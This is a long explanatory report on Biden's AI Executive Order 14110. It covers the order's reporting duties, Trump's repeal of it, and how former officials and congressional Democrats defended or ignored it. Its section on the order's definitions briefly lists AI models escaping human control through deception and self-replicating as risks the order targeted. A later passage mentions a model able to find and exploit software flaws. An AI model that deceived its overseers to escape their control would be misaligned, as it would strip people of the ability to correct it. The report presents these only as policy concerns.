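# How Former Biden Officials and Congressional Democrats Defended Executive Order 14110 After Its Repeal

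## What the Biden order required and why Trump revoked it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. It was broader than any earlier federal action on AI. It directed government agencies to work on standards, reports and guidance, and required developers of the largest AI models to give the government information about them. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Former Biden officials and congressional Democrats have since defended the order or its aims. The strength of their case depends a good deal on what the order actually required and how much of that stopped when Trump revoked it.

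### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, mostly to the executive branch. According to Richards (2021) in *Executive Orders*, a guide written for Congress, its legal force comes from either the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or a power that Congress has delegated. An order with neither basis is only a statement of policy.

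An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or someone with the authority to change it does so. The next president has that authority from the first day and can use it by signing another order, without consulting anyone. Richards gives the example of a notice about union membership that George H. W. Bush made most federal contractors post in 1992. Bill Clinton revoked that order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked George W. Bush's order in 2009.

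Congress can keep presidents from undoing each other's orders by writing an order's terms into a statute, as it did with a series of sanctions on Russia, but it never did so for Executive Order 14110. Biden's order also included the usual closing clause stating that it created no right enforceable in court against the government, so nobody outside government could sue to keep the work going.

### The reporting requirement

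*Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, mostly with instructions to departments. Subsection 4.2 contains the main duties on private companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that performs well, or could be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples were making it easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and escaping human control through deception.

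Such a company had to report its current and planned training activities and how it protected them. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, the trained parameters that for practical purposes are the model, and how it guarded them against theft. Finally, it had to share the results of red-teaming, which means trying to make a model fail or do harm, and describe what it had done about the problems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, was to write guidance for those tests. Until then, companies had to include the results of "any" red-teaming they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. On the plain wording, a developer that had run no such tests had no results to report.

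It is hard to know before training whether a model will be dangerous, so Biden's staff chose a simpler trigger for the reporting duty, the amount of computation used in training. Until Commerce defined its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' existence, location and total computing power. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast internal networking. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations, though real training runs take longer because they fall short of theoretical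 capacity.

Congress had passed no statute on models of this kind, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2024) described the rationale as ensuring that American industry is ready to supply the country's defence. Inside Government Contracts (2024), a legal blog, classed the resulting duty as a mandatory industrial base survey, which is a fair description because companies must answer the government's questions.

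Commerce began with a pilot survey, according to the legal news site Mondaq, and then drafted a permanent rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release of 9 September, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), presented the rule as a way to assess defence-relevant capabilities at the frontier of AI research. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, developers would notify the bureau every quarter of models above 10^26 operations, including their plans for the following six months, and the bureau would then send questions. The bureau had not finalised the rule when Trump took office.

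Section 4.2 required developers to report but did not require approval before release, though news accounts often confuse the two. Once a developer had reported, it could release a model without waiting for an answer, reaching a passing score or obtaining a licence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had publicly supported licensing for advanced models, but the section did not include it. Some of the confusion may come from the order's opening principles, where Biden called for policies to test systems and reduce their risks "before they are put to use". This was a goal for agencies, and the principles included no procedure for meeting it. Biden also allowed for stricter rules later by asking the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways to regulate or oversee models that might help with weapons of mass destruction. These could include requirements for safety evaluations, but recommendations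 to the president would not bind companies.

In another part of section 4.2, Biden told Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks. He based this on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015.

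### Standards, government use and civil rights

The order gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to complete its standards work. This included a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, guidelines for red-teaming, and benchmarks for auditing capabilities that could cause harm, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. Biden also had the Department of Energy build tools to test whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. These provisions did not require companies to follow the resulting guidelines, although Biden asked officials to take steps towards making safety guidance mandatory for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

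The rules for the government's own use of AI were stronger, because a president can instruct federal agencies directly. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees those agencies, had 150 days to issue guidance. Under it, each agency would appoint a chief AI officer and apply minimum safeguards wherever AI affected people's rights or safety: checking data quality, testing for discrimination, notifying the people affected, monitoring the system in use, and letting a human reconsider adverse decisions. Biden also discouraged agencies from imposing blanket bans on generative AI, which is hard to square with the order's reputation for holding AI back.

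The provisions on civil rights, workers and privacy were long but mostly called for reports and guidance. The Attorney General had to report on AI in criminal justice, from sentencing to predictive policing, and the housing department had to explain how fair housing law applies to automated tenant screening. The Labor Department had to publish best practices for employers, and agencies would then consider encouraging their adoption. OMB had to identify the personal data that agencies buy from brokers, and NIST had to write guidelines on techniques that let researchers study a dataset without exposing the individuals in it. The order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and Biden only "encouraged" them to act.

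Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the order had led to guidance on agencies' use of AI in high-risk settings such as government benefits, and a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programmes. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector, and the order's text supports that classification.

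### The repeal and the reasons for it

The Republican Party (2024) had promised to repeal the order in its platform of 8 July 2024. It called the order "dangerous" and said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The party instead supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", but did not say what that would involve.

Trump kept the promise on his first day, but gave no reason specific to AI. In the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), Biden's AI order is the fifty-ninth entry in a list of revocations, between one on Covid vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025), a follow-up from March, gives the total as 78. The only justification applies to the whole list, which is described as "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices". It is doubtful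 that the AI order was deeply unpopular. A 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours AI regulation, found that 69% of voters supported it, including 64% of Republicans.

Trump gave his specific reasons three days later, when he issued Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), says the new order revoked Biden's, although Trump had already revoked it on 20 January. The White House mainly argued that Biden had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies developing and deploying AI, which would stifle private innovation and threaten American technological leadership. It also objected to "government control over AI development" and wanted AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered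 social agendas".

The claim that the order was burdensome is a weak description of the rules in force by January 2025. The reporting duty fell on the few developers able to train at the 10^26 scale and on the owners of very large clusters, and the fact sheet contains no estimate of what compliance cost them. "Control" is the wrong word for a duty to report. Biden had also included measures to speed up visas for AI specialists and to help small firms, which are hard to square with a policy of hindering the industry. The claim is stronger as a worry about future rules, because several of the studies Biden commissioned were preparation for binding rules, and a company could reasonably expect more requirements.

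Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, objected instead to Biden's method. In the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, he complained that Biden had taken "so much unilateral authority" and so derailed bipartisan momentum for a law. It is unclear whether Congress would otherwise have passed one, but because Biden acted alone, a later president could revoke his policy without Congress.

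Executive Order 14179 initially put little in the old order's place. It declared a policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance" and gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write a plan for it (Federal Register, 2025). On 23 July 2025, they delivered the AI Action Plan, a 28-page strategy that TIME (2025) said outlined steps to scale back regulation. Its three pillars are faster innovation, building AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Democrats in Congress attacked the plan immediately, though opposing it did not necessarily mean defending Biden's order.

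### What ended and what survived

Revoking an order cancels the president's instructions but does not undo what agencies have already done under them. In his first January order, Trump therefore had advisers review all actions taken under the revoked orders. In the second, he singled out actions under Executive Order 14110 and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind those that stood in the way of his policy, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". An agency that could not do so directly was to propose the change. Removing a final regulation, such as the one on discrimination in health programmes, normally requires a new rulemaking.

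Anyone could still use the finished reports and technical guidelines, which had already been published and which companies had never been bound to follow. The order to produce more and keep them up to date lapsed.

The revocation also left in place the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tests the most capable models, because Biden's order does not mention it and Commerce had set it up within NIST just after he signed. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

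Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18, its two memoranda on agencies' own use of AI, "as necessary". Government Technology reported that the memoranda covered risk management, acquisition and governance. The replacements, which OMB released in April 2025, kept the chief AI officers.

The revocation removed Biden's additions about AI training runs but left earlier measures related to the cloud provisions in place. In a letter to the Speaker of the House, which Congress printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump confirmed that the 2015 cyber emergency remained in effect. The list of revocations does not include an order he issued on the last full day of his first term, which also concerned foreign customers of American cloud companies.

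The repeal did the most damage to the reporting requirement, which depended on the president's instruction to the Commerce Department. A draft rule that might have made the requirement last longer was unfinished. The repeal did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could issue the same instruction. Until one did, the order no longer required developers of the largest models to tell the federal government what they were training or what their safety tests had found.

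## How Ben Buchanan, Arati Prabhakar and other former officials defended the order

Former Biden officials have spoken often about AI policy since January 2025, but rarely about Executive Order 14110 itself. Alondra Nelson defended the order on the day of its repeal, and Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, later defended its reporting requirement. Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office when Biden signed the order, has mostly criticised what Trump did afterwards.

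### Alondra Nelson on the day of the repeal

Nelson defended the order on 20 January 2025 in a statement on the repeal from the Center for American Progress, a think tank with close ties to the Democratic Party, where she was a senior fellow. According to Foreign Policy, she served in the White House for the first two years of Biden's presidency, leading the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the drafting of a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Those two years ended in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed the order, so other people finished it after she had left government.

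Nelson asked whether it was "too much to ask" that developers be transparent about their safety testing. This is a fair defence of the reporting requirement, which demanded little more than that. But the reports went to the Commerce Department, and the order did not require anyone to publish them, so the public might not have learned the results.

She asked the same about federal agencies setting and upholding standards for cybersecurity and other risks. Biden had asked for such standards, but most did not bind companies, so agencies had little to uphold outside the government's own use of AI.

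Nelson's complaint that there was "no thoughtful replacement" was correct when she made it. Neither Executive Order 14179 nor the later AI Action Plan replaced the reporting requirement. Her charge that the repeal was "payback to Silicon Valley billionaires" is much weaker, because she gave no evidence for it and Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform six months earlier.

She ended by arguing that people won't be able to take advantage of AI's benefits unless the government protects them from its harms. Buchanan and Prabhakar have both made versions of this argument, which is the former officials' main answer to Trump's claim that the order held back innovation.

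### Buchanan's interview with Ezra Klein

Buchanan worked in the White House from 2021 to 2025, finally as Special Adviser for AI. On 4 March 2025, six weeks after the repeal, he appeared on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast in the episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. Klein's main subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Buchanan defined as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. He expected transformative AI of this kind before the end of the decade, according to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*.

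Buchanan told Klein that the Biden administration had been building a foundation for technology that would arrive after it left office and that its successor would have to handle. Klein found this frustrating. Buchanan said the administration had done very little to hold AI back and had asked companies only to share safety data. Klein wondered why the conversation became so vague when it turned to what anyone should do, if perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away. He also wondered whether Biden's officials and their opponents in the industry disagreed about anything more than tone.

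Buchanan answered that officials should have some "intellectual humility" and understand what they are doing before they act. He said someone could consistently expect transformative AI soon without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He made an exception for limits on selling advanced chips to China, which he thought were worth imposing early whatever happened. He also said the AI Safety Institute would help whoever came next.

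This explains reasonably well why Biden imposed so few binding rules, since a duty to report is a sensible first step for a government that does not yet know what to regulate. It is less convincing as a reason for making the duty so limited. Biden's staff could have required developers to run some basic tests without knowing what the rules should be in 2028.

The repeal ended the order's reporting requirement. The institution Buchanan chose as his example survived, but it was not part of the order. If Buchanan and his colleagues expected the most dangerous systems to arrive under a later administration, an executive order was a fragile place to put the main safeguard. Their best excuse, and a reasonable one, is that Congress had given them nothing more durable.

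Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose criticisms Klein raised in the interview, had complained of the opposite problem. In a 2024 video that circulated again in early 2026, he called the administration's push to centralise AI "absolutely horrifying", the partisan site MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported. This is wrong as a description of the order, which required no licence and no approval before release. Anyone could start an AI company without notifying the administration.

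Andreessen has a better case if he meant where officials were heading. Buchanan and Tantum Collins, who was Director for Technology and National Security on Biden's National Security Council from 2023 to 2025, wrote in *The AI Grand Bargain* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that the hands-off American approach had largely "paid dividends" so far. But they added that if a single person could one day use AI to cause a catastrophe, the government would have to consider "sweeping regulations", even if they did some harm to innovation. Someone who thinks AI will never make that possible has reason to worry about officials who are preparing for it.

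The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, instead attacked the forecast that AGI would arrive within two to three years, which he gave "almost zero chance". He argued that language models still made things up and could not reliably apply what they had learned to unfamiliar cases, problems he had listed in a 2001 book. He cited as evidence a model's failures at multiplying very long numbers and the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. He complained that the policies Klein and Buchanan discussed, such as chip controls and huge investments in infrastructure, rested almost entirely on the assumption that AGI was near.

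Marcus praised Buchanan's remark about humility, which he took as doubt about the timing. Klein then emailed Marcus to suggest that Buchanan had meant uncertainty about what to do. Klein's reading fits Buchanan's words better.

Much of Marcus's evidence concerns models that newer ones surpassed long ago, although the two to three years in his forecast do not end until March 2028. Who is right about AGI hardly matters for the order, because a model could help with the weapons and cyberattacks that worried Biden while remaining bad at many ordinary tasks. According to Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, Trump's own officials were reportedly considering oversight of advanced models by May 2026 because Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit software flaws.

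The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, cited the Klein interview to support a different objection. It called the government under both Biden and Trump the "chief enabler" of American AI companies, saying it used investment, executive power and "regulatory inaction" to push them ahead of their competitors. The institute also argued that the promise of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about AI systems that already affect people.

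That last charge is unfair to the parts of the order on benefits, health care and discrimination, which dealt with systems in use at the time. But the AI Now Institute has a point about private companies. Buchanan's easiest reply to Andreessen is that Biden asked very little of the industry, which is what the institute objects to.

### Buchanan on the reporting requirement

Buchanan gave his most direct defence of the order in late 2025 in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a long interview with ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider. The interview is mostly about chips, China and cyber operations, but near the end Schneider asked when the government should step in to shape AI.

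Buchanan replied that a core purpose of government is to manage unlikely but very damaging risks, such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks, that affect everyone and that nobody else may have an incentive to address. The administration had used the Defense Production Act to make companies hand over their safety test results. Trump had repealed this requirement, but Buchanan said he stood by it as "robustly good". He also argued that it placed almost no burden on companies. One chief executive had estimated that complying took "something like one employee-day per year" in total.

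Buchanan did not name the executive or explain what the estimate covered. If it was based on the pilot survey, complying with the permanent rule would presumably have taken longer. The figure is plausible only for reporting test results, since running the tests takes far more work, but the order did not require companies to run any. Even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, compliance would take one person less than half a year, which is trivial for a company able to train a model with 10^26 operations. Trump's White House offered no estimate, so Buchanan's argument is stronger on this point.

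He was much vaguer about what the government gained. He said the duty had "tractable benefits" but described none, and gave no example of a danger that officials discovered through a company's report. The case for the requirement is therefore that it is a low-burden precaution. That may well be enough to justify it, but it is a more modest argument than one based on results.

Buchanan also told Schneider that the government should not prescribe speech, at least outside national security, or tell companies which political views their models must have. He said the administration had focused on risks to national security and safety. This is a useful reply to the Republican charge that Biden was imposing an ideology on AI, and it is accurate about the reporting requirement. But it omits much of the order, which also dealt at length with civil rights, workers and privacy. Republicans were most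 likely to have those provisions in mind, and Buchanan did not defend them.

He was prouder of the people the administration had brought in, "probably more than a thousand" across many agencies in 2023 and 2024. In Foreign Affairs, he and Collins put the number of AI experts hired in the hundreds, which may be a narrower count, and wrote that many had since left or lost their jobs. Their departure helps explain why revoking the order mattered beyond its text, because an agency can keep a finished guideline on its website but will struggle to update it without the people who wrote it.

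### Whether safety rules slow innovation

Buchanan and Collins answered the charge about innovation with the history of American railways. Private companies did most of the planning and building in the 1800s, while the government supplied the legal framework and some safety requirements. They cited standard track gauges, rules on air brakes and requirements for coupling cars together, which "all helped make trains both faster and safer". Buchanan had used the same history in his episode with Klein. Marcus disagreed with much of that episode but thought Buchanan used the railway history very well.

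The railway comparison shows that safety rules need not slow an industry down, but not that Biden's rules would have sped up AI development. Better brakes let a driver safely go faster, and tracks of the same width let trains travel further. Sending test results to the Commerce Department gives a developer no such advantage. The closest equivalents in the order are the technical standards that Biden asked NIST to write, since a good shared test could save every company from inventing its own. But nobody yet has a test that can establish that an AI model is safe, whereas railway engineers knew what a working brake was.

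Buchanan and Collins have better evidence in the companies' behaviour, since companies would be unlikely to volunteer for tests they thought were holding them back. Some AI companies have given CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, access to their models before release, and have praised the government's expertise in national security. Anthropic worked with CAISI and the Department of Energy to check whether models had dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the companies had been the first to say they wanted this kind of help, because the government knows things about biological weapons that they do not.

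All of that testing is voluntary, however, and it continued after the repeal. In the article, Buchanan and Collins ask Trump to strengthen CAISI's voluntary work but do not ask him to restore the reporting requirement. They mostly criticize other policies, including the cancellation of energy projects, looser controls on chips and a $100,000 fee for the visas that skilled workers most commonly use. They do defend one part of the order, on immigration, without naming it. They praise Biden's efforts to make visas easier to get for people with exceptional technical skills, and cite a Georgetown University study in which 70 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. Neither Trump's fact sheet nor Andreessen's complaint addresses this part of the order.

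In 2026, Buchanan and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote in The New York Times that AI safety should not be a partisan issue and that Congress could act immediately, according to The Week's *AI*. A statute would be harder to revoke than an executive order.

### Arati Prabhakar

Prabhakar led OSTP from 2022 to 2025 and played a large part in the events that led to the order. *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) describes how she took a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 to show Biden what the new AI systems could do. That July she told a conference that regulating AI was "like having brakes on a car", because drivers can go faster once they know they are in control. She also said that people would get the full power of AI only when they came to trust it, according to Fortune's *The White House's top A.I. official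 says regulation won't give China advantages*.

She was describing the policy Biden was about to adopt. Her argument about trust is more plausible than the one about speed, since people do avoid products they think are unsafe. A patient or benefits claimant might well trust an AI system more if a person could review its decisions, but it is harder to see how the order's confidential reports to the Commerce Department would reassure people who never saw them.

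Since leaving office, Prabhakar has concentrated on Trump's policies. At Harvard in October 2025, she called his cuts to research funding an "assault" on public investment and said the damage would last for many years even if he reversed it all at once. FedScoop's *Ex-OSTP director* reported that the administration had proposed cutting federal research and development by roughly $44 billion. She argued that companies underinvest in early research because they cannot capture the returns, so the public has to pay for it. For example, forecasters who want to predict the weather with AI need data from government satellites, ships and ocean buoys.

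She did touch on regulation at the same event, saying that getting the benefits of AI will require "grappling with laws and regulations" and that the public sector must "manage and mitigate the harms" (Hughes, 2025, *Former White House science advisor warns of lasting damage*). Biden's order was an attempt to do this, but almost any law on AI would be too.

In November 2025, when a draft order from Trump threatened to punish states that regulated AI, Prabhakar told Fast Company that the federal government had not taken "even the minimal actions", despite broad support in both parties for protecting children. *'Huge red flag'*, the magazine's article, quoted her as saying that it "just makes no sense whatsoever" to tell states to leave the matter to Washington while opposing every step Washington might take. This is a good argument against blocking state laws before there is a federal one,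 but a weak defense of Executive Order 14110, whose main duties on companies concerned weapons and cyberattacks rather than children.

In July 2026 another Biden alumnus, Alex Roark, who had worked at the Federal Communications Commission, launched the American Innovation Policy Forum to shape the Democrats' approach to AI before the 2028 election. The forum plans to hold listening sessions around the country and brief lawmakers, with former Obama and Biden officials as advisers, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). Roark cited a data centre in Utah as an example of a policy failure, and he did not propose restoring Executive Order 14110.

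### Former officials at AI companies

Some people who made or carried out Biden's AI policy now work for companies it affected. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, stepped down shortly after Trump's inauguration and joined Anthropic in March 2025 as head of "beneficial deployments". Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, also went to Anthropic, and Buchanan became an adviser to it, as The Daily Beast reported. Klein had presented Buchanan in March 2025 as having no connection to an AI lab. By the time Buchanan defended the reporting requirement that autumn, he was advising a company it would have covered, which he disclosed in Foreign Affairs and on ChinaTalk.

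David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, treated these moves as an admission of guilt. In 2026 he endorsed Andreessen's complaint, asked his followers to guess where the Biden staff had gone to work, and answered "Anthropic". He had already accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", in a post quoted by 404 Media. Regulatory capture is when a company gets the government to write rules that suit it. Sacks was suggesting that former officials talk up the dangers of AI so that Anthropic can benefit from the regulations.

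The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The group, which criticises the industry from the left, counted more than 100 former senior Biden officials at AI companies and related organisations, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta. It argues that companies hire them to get weak rules and government contracts, and wants a future Democratic administration to keep them out of senior posts.

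These figures make Sacks's story look selective, because more of the officials went to OpenAI than to Anthropic. OpenAI has lobbied for federal law to override state AI laws, so the former officials have not all joined one side of the argument. Anthropic has also recruited from both parties. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2025 that it had hired senior officials from Trump's first administration and publicly supported the AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025).

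The capture theory also fits the reporting requirement poorly. Large companies can gain from regulation whose costs smaller rivals cannot afford, but Biden's compute threshold exempted those rivals and put the duty on companies such as Anthropic. The theory fits chip controls better, since they hold back Chinese competitors, and Anthropic urged Trump to keep them. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* raises that overlap in discussing Buchanan's record. But a policy can help a company and still be right, and Buchanan had argued for the importance of computing power since 2020, before he entered the White House.

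A former official's employer is a reason to check their claims, and most of these claims are easy to check. For example, anyone can read the order and see that it required no licences. The estimate of one employee-day a year is harder to check because an adviser to the industry relayed it from an unnamed executive, and nobody has published the records that would confirm it.

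## What Democrats in Congress said about the repeal and the AI Action Plan

Democrats in Congress said very little about Executive Order 14110 when Trump revoked it, and few issued statements or letters that mentioned the repeal. The main AI bills they backed afterwards would not have restored the order's reporting requirement. They spent most of 2025 attacking the AI Action Plan, cuts to science agencies, and Republican attempts to block state AI laws, which they could do without defending Biden's order.

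### The quiet response to the repeal

Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, called the order "a great step forward" in the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Reacts to Biden Administration Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but said Congress would still need to act. Her statement on Trump's first orders two days after the repeal, *Ranking Member Lofgren Blasts Trump Administration for Gutting Diversity Efforts* (2025), concerned diversity programmes.

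In April 2025 Lofgren and Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, gave opening statements at a hearing on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models had alarmed Washington that winter. Lofgren (2025) accused Trump and Elon Musk of "actively sabotaging our leadership" by firing thousands of government technologists and cancelling research grants. Stevens (2025) wanted to explore "how we test and understand AI risks". She could have pointed out that companies no longer had to share their test results with the government, but neither she nor Lofgren mentioned the revoked order.

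Some explanations are fairly innocent. Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders at once, and members had to choose which to fight over. The firings and cancelled grants hurt people they represented. The reporting requirement had no obvious constituency, and Commerce had never finished the rule.

Advocates were quicker to defend the order. In Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy* (2025), Nicole Gill of Accountable Tech, a nonprofit, said it had protected Americans from AI fraud, discrimination in housing and unsafe tools in health care. "With this order gone, these protections disappear," she said. That overstates the loss, because much of what she listed was guidance, and the laws against fraud and housing discrimination did not depend on the order. Republicans also discussed the order readily. At a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing that spring, they praised Trump for having officials review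 and rescind the work Biden had started, FedScoop reported.

Democrats had bills that overlapped with the order. In 2024 Don Beyer of Virginia urged Congress to support Biden's work by passing the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, according to the Falls Church News-Press' *Beyer Statement On New Administration A.I. Policies* (2024). Congress did not pass it. Another bill would have established the AI Safety Institute in law, but Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked it that year. By late February 2025 nobody had reintroduced it, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025). Cruz's spokesman said the committee's Republicans thought the institute was based on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe.'" John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, replied that weakening NIST would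 "cede ground to China."

The CREATE AI Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte of California, has done better. It would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The resource gives researchers access to computing power, and Biden's order had told the National Science Foundation to launch it as a pilot. The House Science Committee took up the bill in June 2026 with nine other AI bills (Lofgren, 2026, *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*). The research parts of the order were evidently easier for both parties to support than the duties it placed on companies.

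In an April 2025 letter, nearly 50 House Democrats told the Trump administration to stop using unauthorised AI in the cost-cutting drive led by Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), according to Reuters' *Nearly 50 House Democrats say no to unauthorized AI in Trump administration* (2025). The letter served the same aim as Biden's requirement that agencies check and monitor AI that affected people's rights, though its signatories may not have had his order in mind.

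Mark Warner of Virginia named Executive Order 14110 only in June 2026, when he called a new Trump order partly a "rehash" of it in the *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026).

### Responses to the AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was much easier for Democrats to criticize than the repeal, because it showed what Trump wanted instead of Biden's order. Eight Democrats in the bipartisan Congressional AI Caucus, including Beyer and Doris Matsui of California, objected that the plan contained no regulatory structure. Of the July criticisms, this came closest to defending Biden's order, which had started to build one. Their objections to the plan's pressure on states and to an "anti-woke" rule for AI models that agencies buy concerned new policies. They endorsed the plan's support for science and for evaluating models, where Trump was continuing work that Biden had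 begun.

Ed Markey of Massachusetts focused on the procurement rule, which allows agencies to contract only for AI that is "free from top-down ideological bias". He wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI on the day the plan came out, urging them to fight it. *Markey says Trump's AI Action Plan and Executive Order are "factually baseless"* (2025), a release from his office, argues that companies with large federal contracts will make sure their chatbots say nothing that upsets the administration, and that the First Amendment exists to prevent that kind of pressure on private speech.

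Markey has a good point if companies change the models everybody uses to keep their contracts, but a weaker one if they only adjust a version for agencies, since any buyer can specify what it wants. He also accused Republicans of a double standard, because Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, had said that xAI tried to train it "to appeal to the right". This is poor evidence because chatbots often make things up, including about their own training. None of this is relevant to Biden's order, which had no comparable rule about political viewpoints.

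The following week Chuck Schumer, Warner, Chris Coons, Elizabeth Warren and Jack Reed wrote to Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, about the decision to let Nvidia resume selling certain AI chips to China. Axios reported that they called limits on advanced chips "the defining barrier" to China catching up. They also criticised the AI Action Plan for promoting American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Biden restricted chip exports through separate Commerce rules, not through Executive Order 14110, so on chips the senators were defending another part of his record. On open-weight models, they wanted to go further than the order, which had asked for only a study of the risks and benefits.

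### What Democrats asked Michael Kratsios

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser and the director of OSTP, defended the plan before a Senate subcommittee on 10 September 2025. The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), shows that only Republicans brought up Biden's order. Ted Budd of North Carolina, who chaired the hearing, said many had feared the order was an "over-regulatory, European styled approach" that would suffocate start-ups and help China. Kratsios said America's comfortable lead in AI in 2020 had narrowed significantly by 2024. Biden signed the order in October 2023, so it could have affected the lead only at the end of that period, and Kratsios gave no evidence that it did.

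Kratsios then made the more serious accusation that the Biden administration had wanted only "a small handful" of companies building large language models, which the government could control through standards set at NIST. The order does not support this. NIST's guidelines were voluntary for companies, and the compute threshold exempted smaller developers from reporting. The next Democrat to speak, Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware, responded to a Republican senator's complaint about left-wing bias in ChatGPT rather than to Kratsios's accusation. She said the question was whether models were "smart or dumb".

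Kratsios was more persuasive about how to regulate. Hickenlooper asked him whether a national AI law might include regular impact assessments, disclosures to users and privacy protection for training data. Kratsios preferred rules for particular uses, because a medical diagnostic tool and a self-driving car need different rules and already have different regulators. He also supported regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under temporary waivers from existing rules. He said a similar programme for drones in Trump's first term had produced the data behind a new rule on flying them beyond the operator's sight. These are sensible ways to handle AI in medicine or transport, but they are less useful for a general-purpose model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because no single industry regulator is responsible for that risk. The Biden order's reporting requirement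 was aimed at such models.

Hickenlooper also asked about independent testing, which he said would stop companies "grading their own homework". Kratsios replied that the science of evaluation was "certainly not advanced enough" and that improving it would be his first priority for NIST. He thought officials should work out how to measure models before deciding what to measure. This is a reasonable objection to making companies pass a test, but it hardly applies to Biden's reporting requirement, which asked companies for the results of whatever tests they had run.

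Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, mostly praised the plan, pointing out that it called for standards, research computing and AI education, all subjects of bills the committee had approved. In her written questions, she welcomed the decision to preserve CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, and asked Kratsios to support putting it into law. He did not commit to that, but promised to work with her on legislation about NIST. Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, planned to reintroduce their bill to authorise CAISI. The bill would promote voluntary standards but would not restore the reporting requirement.

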